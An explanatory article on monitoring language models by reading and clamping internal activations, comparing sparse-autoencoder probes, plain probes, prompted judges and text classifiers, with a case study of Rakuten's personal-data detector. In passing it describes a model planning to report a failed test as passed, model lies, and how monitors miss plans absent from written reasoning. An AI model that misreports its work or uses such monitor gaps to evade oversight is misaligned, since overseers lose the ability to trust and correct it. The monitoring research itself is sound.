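# Monitoring and clamping a language model's internal features to detect deception, personal data and policy violations

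## Reading and altering a model's internal activity

A large language model produces text through a long series of calculations, and whoever runs the model can inspect the intermediate numbers. Researchers and companies read these numbers to detect when a model is making a false statement, when a message contains someone's address or phone number, or when a request asks for help with something the provider forbids. They also overwrite some of the numbers while the model runs, which changes its output. The usual alternative is a filter that works on the text alone. A comparison of the two approaches has to cover how many targets each misses, how often each raises a false alarm, what each costs and how easily someone can evade it.

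### Activations and probes

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a large model, this vector is a list of thousands of numbers. The activation depends on the earlier text as well as the token itself, so the word "shot" has different activations in sentences about vaccines and basketball.

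A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations while keeping the model frozen. The simplest version, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the products (the dot product). It then adds a constant and converts the total into a probability.

Suppose each activation had only three numbers. A probe for fraud has the weights (1, −2, 0.5) and the constant −4, and one token has the activation (2, −1, 2). The dot product is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and adding the constant gives 1, which the standard sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.73. Another token has the activation (3, 1, 2). Its dot product is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and adding the constant gives −2, or a probability of 0.12. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first token.

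The weights come from labelled examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives every token its example's label and adjusts the weights until the probabilities best fit the labels. This method is rough, since even the word "the" counts as a positive case in a positive example. A monitor usually has to classify a whole message, so it must also combine the token scores into one number, such as their average or maximum.

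Probes need little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that the monitored model already computes its activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic.

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual justification for expecting a weighted sum of activations to detect something as abstract as fraud. It is the hypothesis that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in the space of its activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) adopts it in work on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The weighted sum is a dot product, which measures how far an activation extends in a given direction, so a linear probe suits any concept for which the hypothesis holds. Other concepts may need a more complicated probe.

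### Sparse autoencoders and the labels of features

A probe can detect only what its trainers chose to look for, and they need labeled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained without labels, is meant to break an activation down into parts that a person can interpret.

The individual numbers in an activation are poor candidates for such parts. Templeton and colleagues rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than its activations have numbers by using almost perpendicular directions. Under this hypothesis, each number contributes to many unrelated concepts. An SAE therefore rewrites the activation using a much larger set of units, called features, and its training pushes it to use only a few of them at a time.

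It has two halves. The encoder computes a strength for each feature from the activation h:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature number i, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Each feature is thus something like a small linear probe that no one has told what to look for. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are active:

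ĥ = b₀ + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, and b₀ is another constant. Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimise the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the feature strengths. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE without the penalty could reproduce its input without separating anything, while too heavy a penalty loses information. Some later designs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

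Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The rebuilt activation, ĥ, never exactly matches the original, h. The difference, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error, which may contain information that a monitor needs but no feature captures.

There are two ways to build a detector from an SAE. The simpler is to pick one feature and raise an alarm when its strength passes a threshold. The other is to train an SAE probe, which takes the feature strengths as input instead of the raw activation. Like any other probe, it needs labelled examples, but its weights apply to named features, so a person can check what it relies on.

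Training produces features identified only by number, so they have to be labeled afterwards. A person can label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. This is impractical for millions of features, so researchers use another language model to label them. The technique goes back to work on single neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in the older model GPT-2.

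Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to SAEs. Their method runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and records where each feature is active. An explainer model then receives 40 short passages for a feature, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a description. A scorer model receives the description and a new mix of passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. A description gets a low score if it does not help with these predictions.

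Another method, described by Shu and colleagues, labels a feature by comparing its direction with the vectors the model uses for output words and listing the words that match best. Any automatic label can mislead. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) treats a label from a single pass as a hypothesis to be tested against counterexamples.

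### Clamping

Clamping means holding a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. If z is the feature's present value, c the chosen value and d its decoder direction, the later layers of the model receive

h′ = h + (c − z)d

in place of h. The equation follows from the procedure of Templeton and colleagues. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, change one feature inside the reconstruction from z to c, and add the error back as it was. Everything else cancels out. Without the last step the later layers would get a degraded copy of the activation, and it would be unclear whether a change in the output came from the clamp or from the copying.

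In the activation (2, −1, 2) used earlier, a feature with the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a value of 1. To hold the feature at 6, the clamp adds 6 − 1 = 5 units of the direction, or (0, 3, 4), and the activation becomes (2, 2, 6). To switch the feature off, the clamp subtracts one unit, which leaves (2, −1.6, 1.2). If the feature is already at 6 on the next token, a clamp set to 6 adds nothing. Steering by addition, as Wu and colleagues define it, instead adds the same multiple of a direction to every activation, regardless of what the activation already contains.

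Papers measure c on different scales. Templeton and colleagues express it as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and typically try values from −10 to 10. (The encoder never produces negative values, but a researcher can set them.) At extreme settings, such as 100 times the maximum, the model tends to repeat a single token endlessly. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead set the feature's activation itself to a constant, so a clamp of 10 may be a very different intervention in one paper than in another.

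Researchers clamp features for three purposes, and evidence that clamping works for one of them does not carry over to the others.

**Testing whether a feature causes a behaviour.** A feature could respond reliably to descriptions of fraud and have no effect on anything the model writes. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that no collection of activating passages can rule this out, so they test for it by clamping. For a feature labelled "errors in code", the test is to raise it on a correct program, lower it on a faulty one, and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. In this experimental use, the clamp has to produce a visible effect, but its side effects matter little.

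A monitor can switch on an intervention only when it detects a problem. According to *GAPS* (2026), this gating leaves harmless text untouched and preserves more of the model's general ability. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) describes a full control loop in which a classifier computes a risk score from SAE features, first for the prompt and then for each new token. The intervention starts when the score rises above an upper threshold and stops only when it falls below a lower one, which prevents rapid switching when the score hovers around a single value. This design uses an added shift rather than a clamp, but the same switch could control a clamp. A gated clamp does nothing about cases the detector misses, and it disturbs harmless exchanges that the detector flags.

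O'Brien and colleagues hold a feature connected with refusal at a high value all the time, so that the model declines more requests. This requires no retraining or detector, but it alters the model's computation in every exchange, including the great majority that pose no problem.

### Filters that read only text

A behavioural filter is a monitor whose only input is text. One common form is the fine-tuned classifier. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a classification layer, then training the whole model on labelled examples. The classifier can use the full wording and context of a message, but a change of policy requires new examples and more training.

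A prompted judge avoids the training. It is an ordinary language model given a written instruction, for example to decide whether a request seeks help with a cyber attack, and operators can change the policy by rewriting the instruction. But a second model has to process every exchange, which Kramár and colleagues note may double the cost of the service if the judge is about as capable as the model it monitors.

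A judge can also read the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. It can then catch a plan that does not appear in the answer, such as a plan to report a failed test as passed. This method fails if the model writes no steps or if the steps omit what actually produced the answer.

A text filter has no access to activations, and how much this matters depends on what it is meant to detect. A good enough classifier could in principle identify a request for malware from the words alone, and the same is largely true of a phone number in a customer's message. For these targets, the main advantage of a probe is that it takes less compute. Deception is harder to detect from text because the same false sentence can be an honest error or a lie. A probe could help distinguish the two if the model's activations differ between them, which has to be tested.

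Activation monitors also require access to the model's internal activity. A company that uses a model only through someone else's service lacks this access, but it can still run a text filter on the model's output.

The two approaches can be combined in a cascade, where a monitor that needs little computation checks everything and forwards some items to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe's verdict stands if its score is below the lower threshold (harmless) or above the upper one (harmful), and a prompted model decides the cases in between. McKenzie and colleagues instead forward a fixed share of the items, those whose probe scores are closest to the median, and average the two monitors' scores. A cascade may also forward everything that the probe flags. A false alarm from the probe then uses some computation but does not affect a user, so the probe can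 be oversensitive. None of these designs catches a harmful item that the probe confidently passes, because the second monitor never receives it.

### Error measures and the base rate

A monitor's recall is the share of target items it flags, and its miss rate is one minus recall. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

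Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of targets flagged and the share of harmless items passed, and guessing would score 0.5. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing would again score 0.5. If two targets score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless items score 0.7 and 0.2, the target scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would choose, so two monitors with the same AUROC can differ widely in recall at a false positive rate of 1%. McKenzie and colleagues report recall at that rate alongside AUROC for their monitors.

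Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets. Unlike the other measures, it depends on how common the targets are, and they may be very rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful and a monitor has 90% recall. The table shows the outcome at two false positive rates.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 90 | 90 |
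| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 15% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 95.0% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. An operator who blocked every flagged exchange would block about 10,000 harmless ones to stop 90 harmful ones. At 0.05%, roughly one alarm in seven is real and a team of reviewers might keep up with the queue, although balanced accuracy is almost the same as at 1%.

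Test sets often hide this problem because many contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. On 500 of each, the monitor with the 1% false positive rate would flag 450 harmful items and 5 harmless ones, a precision of about 99%. Recall and the false positive rate may also change in use if real traffic differs from the monitor's training data, which is known as distribution shift.

A cascade is one way to get from the left column of the table to the right. The probe with the 1% false positive rate forwards about 10,090 exchanges, or 1% of the traffic, to a prompted judge, which takes more compute per exchange. If the judge clears 95% of the harmless ones, about 500 false alarms remain, and the false positive rate of the whole system is 0.05%. Recall stays at 90% only if the judge also confirms all 90 of the harmful exchanges it receives. If it confirms only 80, recall drops to 80%.

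## Personal data in customer messages at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese online services company with more than 44 million monthly users in Japan, runs AI agents that take messages in Japanese and English. Some messages contain names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, which Rakuten wanted to filter out before any further processing. It built an SAE probe for this with Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting and altering models' internal activity, and then put the probe into service. Goodfire's 2025 research post *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written by staff of both companies, describes the project. Goodfire calls it the first known business use of SAEs as a guardrail, meaning an automatic check on a language model's inputs or outputs.

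According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a customer story for prospective buyers, the project aimed to keep personal data away from the outside companies that supply models. It prioritized recall because a missed phone number may reach those companies, while a false alarm removes a few harmless words. The detector also had to be cheap to run because it would check every message.

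### From a message to token labels

Rakuten's detector uses the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B (an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters), which processes the same message as the main model that answers the customer. Goodfire calls this a sidecar. It gives a company activations to probe even when the main model belongs to someone else, but it requires running a full extra model, which a probe on the main model avoids. The detector also has no access to the main model's internal state. Like a behavioural filter, it works only from the text, and the sidecar's activations serve as a richer description of that text.

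The detector handles a message in four steps:

1. It cuts the message into pieces of at most 128 tokens. In Goodfire's tests, neighbouring pieces overlapped by 32 tokens. Activations tend to grow larger as a text gets longer, which can throw off a probe, and short pieces limit this effect.
2. Llama processes each piece, and the detector records every token's activation at the end of layer 12, a list of 4,096 numbers.
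3. The SAE's encoder turns each activation into 32,768 feature strengths. Goodfire had trained the SAE beforehand on English and Japanese web text.
4. A random forest gives each token one of five labels: name, address, phone number, email address or none.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether feature 2,041 is stronger than 0.3, to reach a label. The trees are trained on different random samples of the training examples, and the forest combines their labels. Unlike a linear probe, a forest can make one feature count only when another is active. For example, a feature for digits might indicate an address only when a feature for street names is also active.

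Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, found that a threshold on a single feature works poorly for detecting personal data. They trained an SAE on Llama 3 8B and picked the feature that best identified each of 24 kinds of personal data. These features had an average accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They also trained an SAE with labels, reserving one feature for each kind, and the reserved features reached 0.91. For phone numbers, usernames and IP addresses, the ordinary SAE needed more than 750 features to match that. Their SAEs kept 2,048 features active on every token, far more than usual, so these concepts may be spread across fewer features in other SAEs. The result still supports Goodfire's choice of a classifier that can use all the features.

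### Synthetic training data and three test sets

A language model wrote all the training messages, because Goodfire and Rakuten did not want to train on real customers' personal data and Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data when it designed the method. The detector therefore had to work on real messages after training only on synthetic ones, and nobody could measure this distribution shift in advance.

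Invented personal data can differ from real data in ways that a classifier will learn. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) list patterns that they had to remove from machine-written documents and also noticed in many other test sets. Phone numbers contained the fictional exchange 555, and account numbers ran in sequence, as in 123456. A few surnames, such as Okafor, recurred often, and supposedly random keys alternated between letters and digits. A detector trained on such data could learn to look for 555 and score very well on synthetic tests, but miss ordinary phone numbers.

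Goodfire measured the effect of the shift with three test sets:

- **Synthetic.** These messages came from the same source as the training data.
- **Adjusted synthetic.** This set mixed such messages with others written to imitate the format of production data and its proportions of names, addresses and so on.
- **Real.** These were production messages from Rakuten. They varied more in format and length than the training data, and the kinds of personal data occurred in different proportions.

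### Exact and partial matches

The forest labels individual tokens, but a customer's address spans many. Goodfire therefore scored whole entities, such as a complete address, in two ways. An exact match requires the predicted entity to begin and end at the same tokens as the true one. A partial match requires the detector to mark at least half of the entity's tokens as personal data of any kind, so an address labeled as a name still counts.

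Suppose a customer writes "Please deliver to 14 Willow Road, Leeds, LS99 1XY", and the address consists of ten tokens: 14, Willow, Road, a comma, Leeds, a comma, LS, 99, 1 and XY.

| Tokens marked as address | Share of address covered | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | Found | Found |
| All ten, plus the word "to" | 100% | Missed | Found |
| 14 Willow Road, Leeds, | 60% | Missed | Found |
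| LS99 1XY | 40% | Missed | Missed |

If the detector marks the harmless word "to" along with the address, the filter removes the whole address, but the result counts as a miss under the exact measure. Under the partial measure, a detector that stops after "Leeds" succeeds even though the postcode gets through. Neither measure shows how much personal data escapes. A detector that marked every token would score 100% on partial recall, so that score needs to be read together with the number of false alarms.

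### Results against other probes and a text classifier

Goodfire compared the SAE probe with several probes on the raw layer-12 activations. The best simple one used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Goodfire also tested two attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, one using raw activations and the other SAE features. The SAE probe had the highest recall of all the probes and generalized much better to real messages than the raw-activation probes did. The attention probes performed between the SAE probe and the raw-activation probes, even after Goodfire tried many settings.

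On synthetic test data, SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations with Japanese messages and with a mix of Japanese and English, but not with English alone. The Japanese comparison used another version of Llama and a larger SAE, so it does not isolate the effect of language. When Goodfire corrupted between 1% and 50% of the training labels, for example by marking part of a name as an address, the SAE probes generally did better, including in English. The researchers were surprised that SAE probes did better at all, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) and other work had found that they usually do not.

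Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, to label tokens as a text-only alternative to the SAE probe. The training data was synthetic, as it was for the probes. On Rakuten's task, DeBERTa equalled the SAE probe on exact match and beat it on partial match, without needing a sidecar or an SAE.

Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is better in some settings, but argues that probes make it easier for a company to start detecting something new. Retraining a fine-tuned classifier can harm its performance on the old task, and using a separate classifier for each task means running several models on every message. Any number of probes can use the same sidecar's activations with almost no extra computation, and adding a probe doesn't change the existing ones.

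This argument is stronger the more detectors a company needs. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so one pass through an eight-billion-parameter sidecar takes about as much computation as 20 passes through a DeBERTa with 0.4 billion (a typical size for the large version). DeBERTa therefore needs far less computation for one detector, but the sidecar could need less if a company runs dozens that would each require their own model. Goodfire reports no experiment in which it added a detector, and the argument applies equally to probes on raw activations. Goodfire also found the SAE probe's features very interpretable in early checks but did not publish those results.

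### Comparison with prompted judges

In the post's best-known result, the SAE probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations achieved an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same model to find the personal data itself. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

The gap shows that Llama's activations contain information about personal data that a prompt does not elicit. It does not show that reading activations is better than reading text, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the judge had only an instruction. The SAE probe did no better than DeBERTa, which was also trained on examples.

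Larger models did better as judges. According to Goodfire, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, performed about as well as the probe but cost 10 and 500 times as much. A company that checks every customer message therefore has a strong financial reason to prefer a probe to a prompted judge. The same reason applies to a small text classifier, which Goodfire's cost comparison leaves out.

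According to the customer story, the saving is 15 to 500 times and the system has "best-in-class recall", but in the research post DeBERTa had higher recall on partial match.

### False alarms and other missing figures

Goodfire's text gives no false positive rate for production traffic. The F1 score cannot replace it because F1, like precision, depends on how common the targets are. Suppose 1,000 test messages contain 1,000 personal details, and a detector finds 960 of them and raises 40 false alarms. Precision, recall and F1 are all 96%. If 1,000 ordinary messages contain only 20 such details and the detector still raises 40 false alarms, then at the same recall it finds about 19 details, but about two thirds of its alarms are false and F1 falls to about 48%.

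A false alarm does less damage here than in a system that blocks whole exchanges, but it can still spoil an answer. For example, a customer might ask about a shop's opening hours and the filter might remove the shop's address. How often this happens at Rakuten is unknown.

Most of the recall and F1 values for the three test sets appear only in charts. The text ranks the methods without giving the gaps between them, and it does not link the 96% to a particular test set. It also does not compare the probe with the kind of filter companies already use. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that production systems often combine trained classifiers with fixed patterns for items such as email addresses and card numbers. A pattern can catch most email addresses with very little computation, so it would be useful to know how much the probe adds to such a system.

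The authors also have an interest in the outcome, since Goodfire sells the technique and Rakuten uses it. In February 2026 Goodfire announced, in a note added to its older post *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. The note does not mention Rakuten, so it is not evidence that the deployment has ended.

### Text-based detectors on public tests

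Public test results give some idea of how well text-based detectors, Rakuten's alternatives, can work, though none of the tests used Rakuten's messages. In 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which labels tokens in eight categories, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token. OpenAI built it by converting a left-to-right language model into a classifier that can use the words on both sides of a token. On the public test set PII-Masking-300k, it had a precision of 94% and a recall of 98%, for an F1 of 96%.

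Text classifiers also perform worse under distribution shift. In one OpenAI test on specialised text, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 54%, which rose to 96% after fine-tuning on a small amount of data from the same domain. Rakuten had decided not to train on customers' messages, which ruled out this remedy.

Scores were much lower on RedactionBench, a set of 200 documents, about half of them based on real ones such as medical notes, tax forms and leases. Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 detectors on it. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1, level with the best model of DeBERTa's general type, while large general-purpose models that could edit the documents scored up to 0.71. RedactionBench's scoring is stricter than F1. It adds up how much of each clearly sensitive entity the detector covers, then divides by the number of such entities plus penalties for removing harmless text and for imprecise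 boundaries. The drop from 0.96 to 0.58 therefore reflects both harder documents and stricter scoring.

Detecting personal data is difficult partly because it is hard to decide what counts. The same phone number may be harmless in a public directory and sensitive in a medical record. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to mark what they would remove from documents. They marked 89% of the entities that the researchers considered sensitive in any context, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Some participants marked nearly all of the context-dependent entities, while others marked hardly any. On a subset of 48 documents, the participants' majority choices scored 0.77, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.4 and 0.64 for Privacy Filter. Rakuten's four categories avoid part of this problem, but a detector that marks every address still doesn't distinguish a customer's home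 address from a restaurant's.

### Other detectors that use activations

As at Rakuten, independent research on a related task found that probes did much better than a prompted model of the same size but did not beat a fine-tuned classifier. *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (Popovič and Färber, 2024) trained probes on older open models, such as GPT-2 XL, to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The probes reached an F1 of about 84% to 85%. Prompting two of the same models with five examples gave 40% and 50%, while the best fine-tuned text classifier reached 95%.

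Their work also shows why labelling one token at a time is difficult. A model such as Llama reads from left to right, so it computes the activation for "New York" in "New York Film Festival" before it reaches "Festival". The probe therefore labels the words as a place, although they are part of an event's name. Similarly, the "14" at the start of an address looks like any other number. Popovič and Färber trained another probe to find where each name begins and ends, using the model's attention weights (which set how much each token draws on earlier ones), and then gave the whole name the label of its last token. On the data they used to choose among designs, this raised F1 from 71% to 90%.

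DeBERTa reads in both directions, so it does not have this problem. Goodfire found that the SAE probe tied with DeBERTa on exact match and lost to it on partial match. If this problem explained DeBERTa's lead, the probe should have done worst on exact match, where missing the first token is enough to fail, so something else must account for the lead.

*ToMMeR* (2025) also detects mentions of entities from the early layers of frozen models, without sorting them into types. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each layer of a model to separate texts with an email address from texts without one, to find the best layer at which to suppress such information. The labels came from a fixed text pattern, so that pattern would have scored 100%. The experiment shows where the information is easiest to read, but not whether a probe would detect addresses better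 than the pattern.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, tested whether a probe can find personal data in a long document. They took texts of up to 2,048 tokens and inserted a passage with synthetic personal data into half of them. A probe that used the average of all the activations in a text classified 72% of the texts correctly. Averaging dilutes the signal, because a 20-token address makes up about 1% of a 2,048-token text. A probe that scored every token and kept the highest scores, a design Kramár and colleagues had developed for Gemini, classified 100% correctly.

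Zhang and colleagues' own method also scored 100%. It uses a small extra layer that some recent models include to speed up their output by drafting upcoming tokens. This layer has already processed the document, so the probe only adds one more learned input and classifies the result. This avoids the extra computation of a sidecar, but it requires access to the main model, and it flags a document without locating the personal data in it. The test had only 100 documents, so a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Pasted passages may be easy to spot because the subject changes abruptly, and the experiment included no real customer messages.

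## Sparse features compared with plain probes

At Rakuten, an SAE probe generalized to real messages better than probes on the raw activations. Most researchers who made the same comparison elsewhere found no such advantage. Because SAEs take a lot of computation to train, it matters whether they improve detection.

An SAE computes its features from the activation alone, so it cannot add information, and it may lose some. Any benefit over a plain probe must come from how the features represent that information.

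Suppose a researcher has 200 labelled messages and a 4,000-number activation for each. Many sets of probe weights fit all 200 examples perfectly, and some rely on coincidences in the data, such as the harmful messages being shorter. A probe limited to a few meaningful features can fit fewer such coincidences, so it should need fewer examples and cope better with wrong labels and distribution shift. This works only if the SAE has features close to the target concept, because otherwise the limit just removes information.

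Features may also make it easier to combine information from across a long message. Max-pooling keeps the highest value that each feature reaches in the text. For a feature that responds to phone numbers, the maximum indicates whether the message contains one. Max-pooling makes less sense for raw activations, because each number contributes to many unrelated concepts, any of which may have produced the maximum.

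### A benchmark of 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing spam, ungrammatical sentences or front-page headlines. Kantamneni and colleagues used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, at the last token of each text. To build an SAE probe, they compared each feature's average strength on the positive and negative examples, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most, and fitted a linear probe to them. The baselines were a linear probe on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers, including XGBoost.

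A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will get some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who must choose a method before seeing test results. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its test AUROC. They did this with the five baselines alone and then with SAE probes added as options.

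With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. The main results were the same on Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose activations Rakuten's detector uses.

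SAE probes also often did worse under distribution shift, which the researchers tested on eight tasks. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences. The feature was not active on the French phrase, so it had captured the English wording rather than the concept.

The project's first results had been more favourable. On about 60 tasks, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of task and training-set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. The researchers concluded that SAE probes were useful when data was scarce or mislabelled. They withdrew this conclusion after expanding the benchmark and strengthening the comparison.

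Max-pooling produced another apparent success. On a random sample of the tasks, SAE probes using only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time, while max-pooled SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. But the pooled probes used activations from the whole text and the baselines used only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore added an attention probe, which combines the raw activations hₜ of all the tokens:

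score = Σₜ aₜ(v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

Training sets two lists of weights: v, which scores each token as a linear probe would, and q, which determines how much each token counts. Suppose three tokens have v-scores of −1, −1 and 4, and q-scores of 0, 0 and 3. The third token receives about 91% of the weight, and the combined score is 3.5, whereas a simple average would be 0.7. With this baseline available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

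An earlier positive result from Anthropic, on text related to biological weapons, has the same weakness. Its baseline max-pooled the raw activations, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly.

### Harmful intent in prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to recognize prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, a task closer to actual monitoring. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to generalize better than a plain probe because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

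The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added jailbreaks (wording designed to make a model comply with a forbidden request) to some of the harmful prompts and still labeled them "harmful" whether or not the model complied. It also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for instance by asking only how many words they contained, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting alarming words.

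The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and tested under distribution shift on another 3,850 from other collections. These included harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, as well as jailbreaks and innocuous instructions absent from the training data.

The plain linear probe on the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect on both the familiar and the shifted data. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes on five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on the familiar data but did worse than the plain probe on the shifted data, where the team had predicted they would do better.

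The original SAEs had not been trained on the chat model's replies, which might have made them unsuitable, so the team trained them further on conversations. This clearly improved the best single feature, but the SAE probes still did not match the plain probe. Probes on the rebuilt activation, ĥ, were also generally a little worse than probes on the original, h, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the plain probe may combine many weaker signals. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results and negative results from other groups.

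Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such tests do not show whether SAEs decompose activations well. In his view, they test whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on a small number of sensible concepts. Even with a perfect SAE, he argued, a probe on a few features might generalize no better than a plain probe. For example, if recognizing harmful intent takes a hundred concepts with small weights, a perfect SAE would have a feature for each, but a probe limited to five features would miss most of them.

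A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a major gap suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts. The disagreement is mainly about whether better SAEs would change the result. Either way, the plain probe detected harmful intent better in this test.

### Different budgets of data and computation

OpenAI researchers got a more favourable result for SAEs. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used the activations of a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and positive film reviews. They compared four methods while varying the number of labelled examples:

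- **Prompted model.** GPT-4o reads the passage and a question, such as whether it contains violence. The score is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token.
- **Plain probe.** A linear probe uses the raw activation at the passage's last token.
- **Prompted probe.** GPT-4o reads the passage and the question, but a linear probe on the last activation gives the verdict instead of the model's own answer.
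- **SAE probe.** A linear probe uses the 1,000 max-pooled features that best separate the training examples.

The two prompted methods, unlike the others, require another pass through the model for every passage. If the question comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result for each question, so checking an additional category requires only a few more tokens.

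The prompted probe was generally best with few training examples. With many examples, the SAE probe was about as good, and both could beat the prompted model. All the probes were much better than the prompted model at recognizing GPT-4o's wrong answers to factual questions. SAE probes generally outperformed plain ones, except on film reviews when training data was scarce. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last activation already summarizes a review's sentiment, so pooling the other tokens mostly adds noise.

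Their recommendations depend on which resources are available:

| Labelled examples | Computation available | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|
| None | Extra pass for each passage | Prompted model |
| Available | Extra pass for each passage | Prompted probe |
| Plentiful | Enough to train an SAE, but no extra pass | SAE probe |
| Available | Neither | Plain probe |

The SAE was expensive to train. It had about 512,000 features, and its training used 136 billion tokens of ordinary text, followed by 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. A developer who needs many detectors can spread that cost over all of them, but a plain probe doesn't need an SAE.

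The case for the SAE probe is also weaker than the table suggests because the comparison left out attention probes. In Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark, adding an attention probe removed more than half of the pooled SAE probes' wins, and it might have had a similar effect here. Tillman and Mossing did try max-pooling the raw activations, but this made the plain probe worse.

The SAE probe's advantage also did not hold reliably when the test data differed from the training data. Tillman and Mossing tested harassment and violence detectors on languages absent from the training data and when the format changed between single messages and longer conversations. At a given level of performance on familiar data, the SAE probe transferred worse than the plain probe in two of the four comparisons. The prompted probe transferred at least as well as the plain probe in all four. The full test set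 contained only 149 passages with harassment and 222 with violence, so small differences are uncertain.

Tillman and Mossing report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, trained on a different and larger dataset, equalled or slightly beat their best methods for harassment and violence. They did not run a controlled comparison with a fine-tuned text classifier. At Rakuten, a small text classifier also did at least as well as the SAE probe.

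### Lies told by Gemma 2 27B

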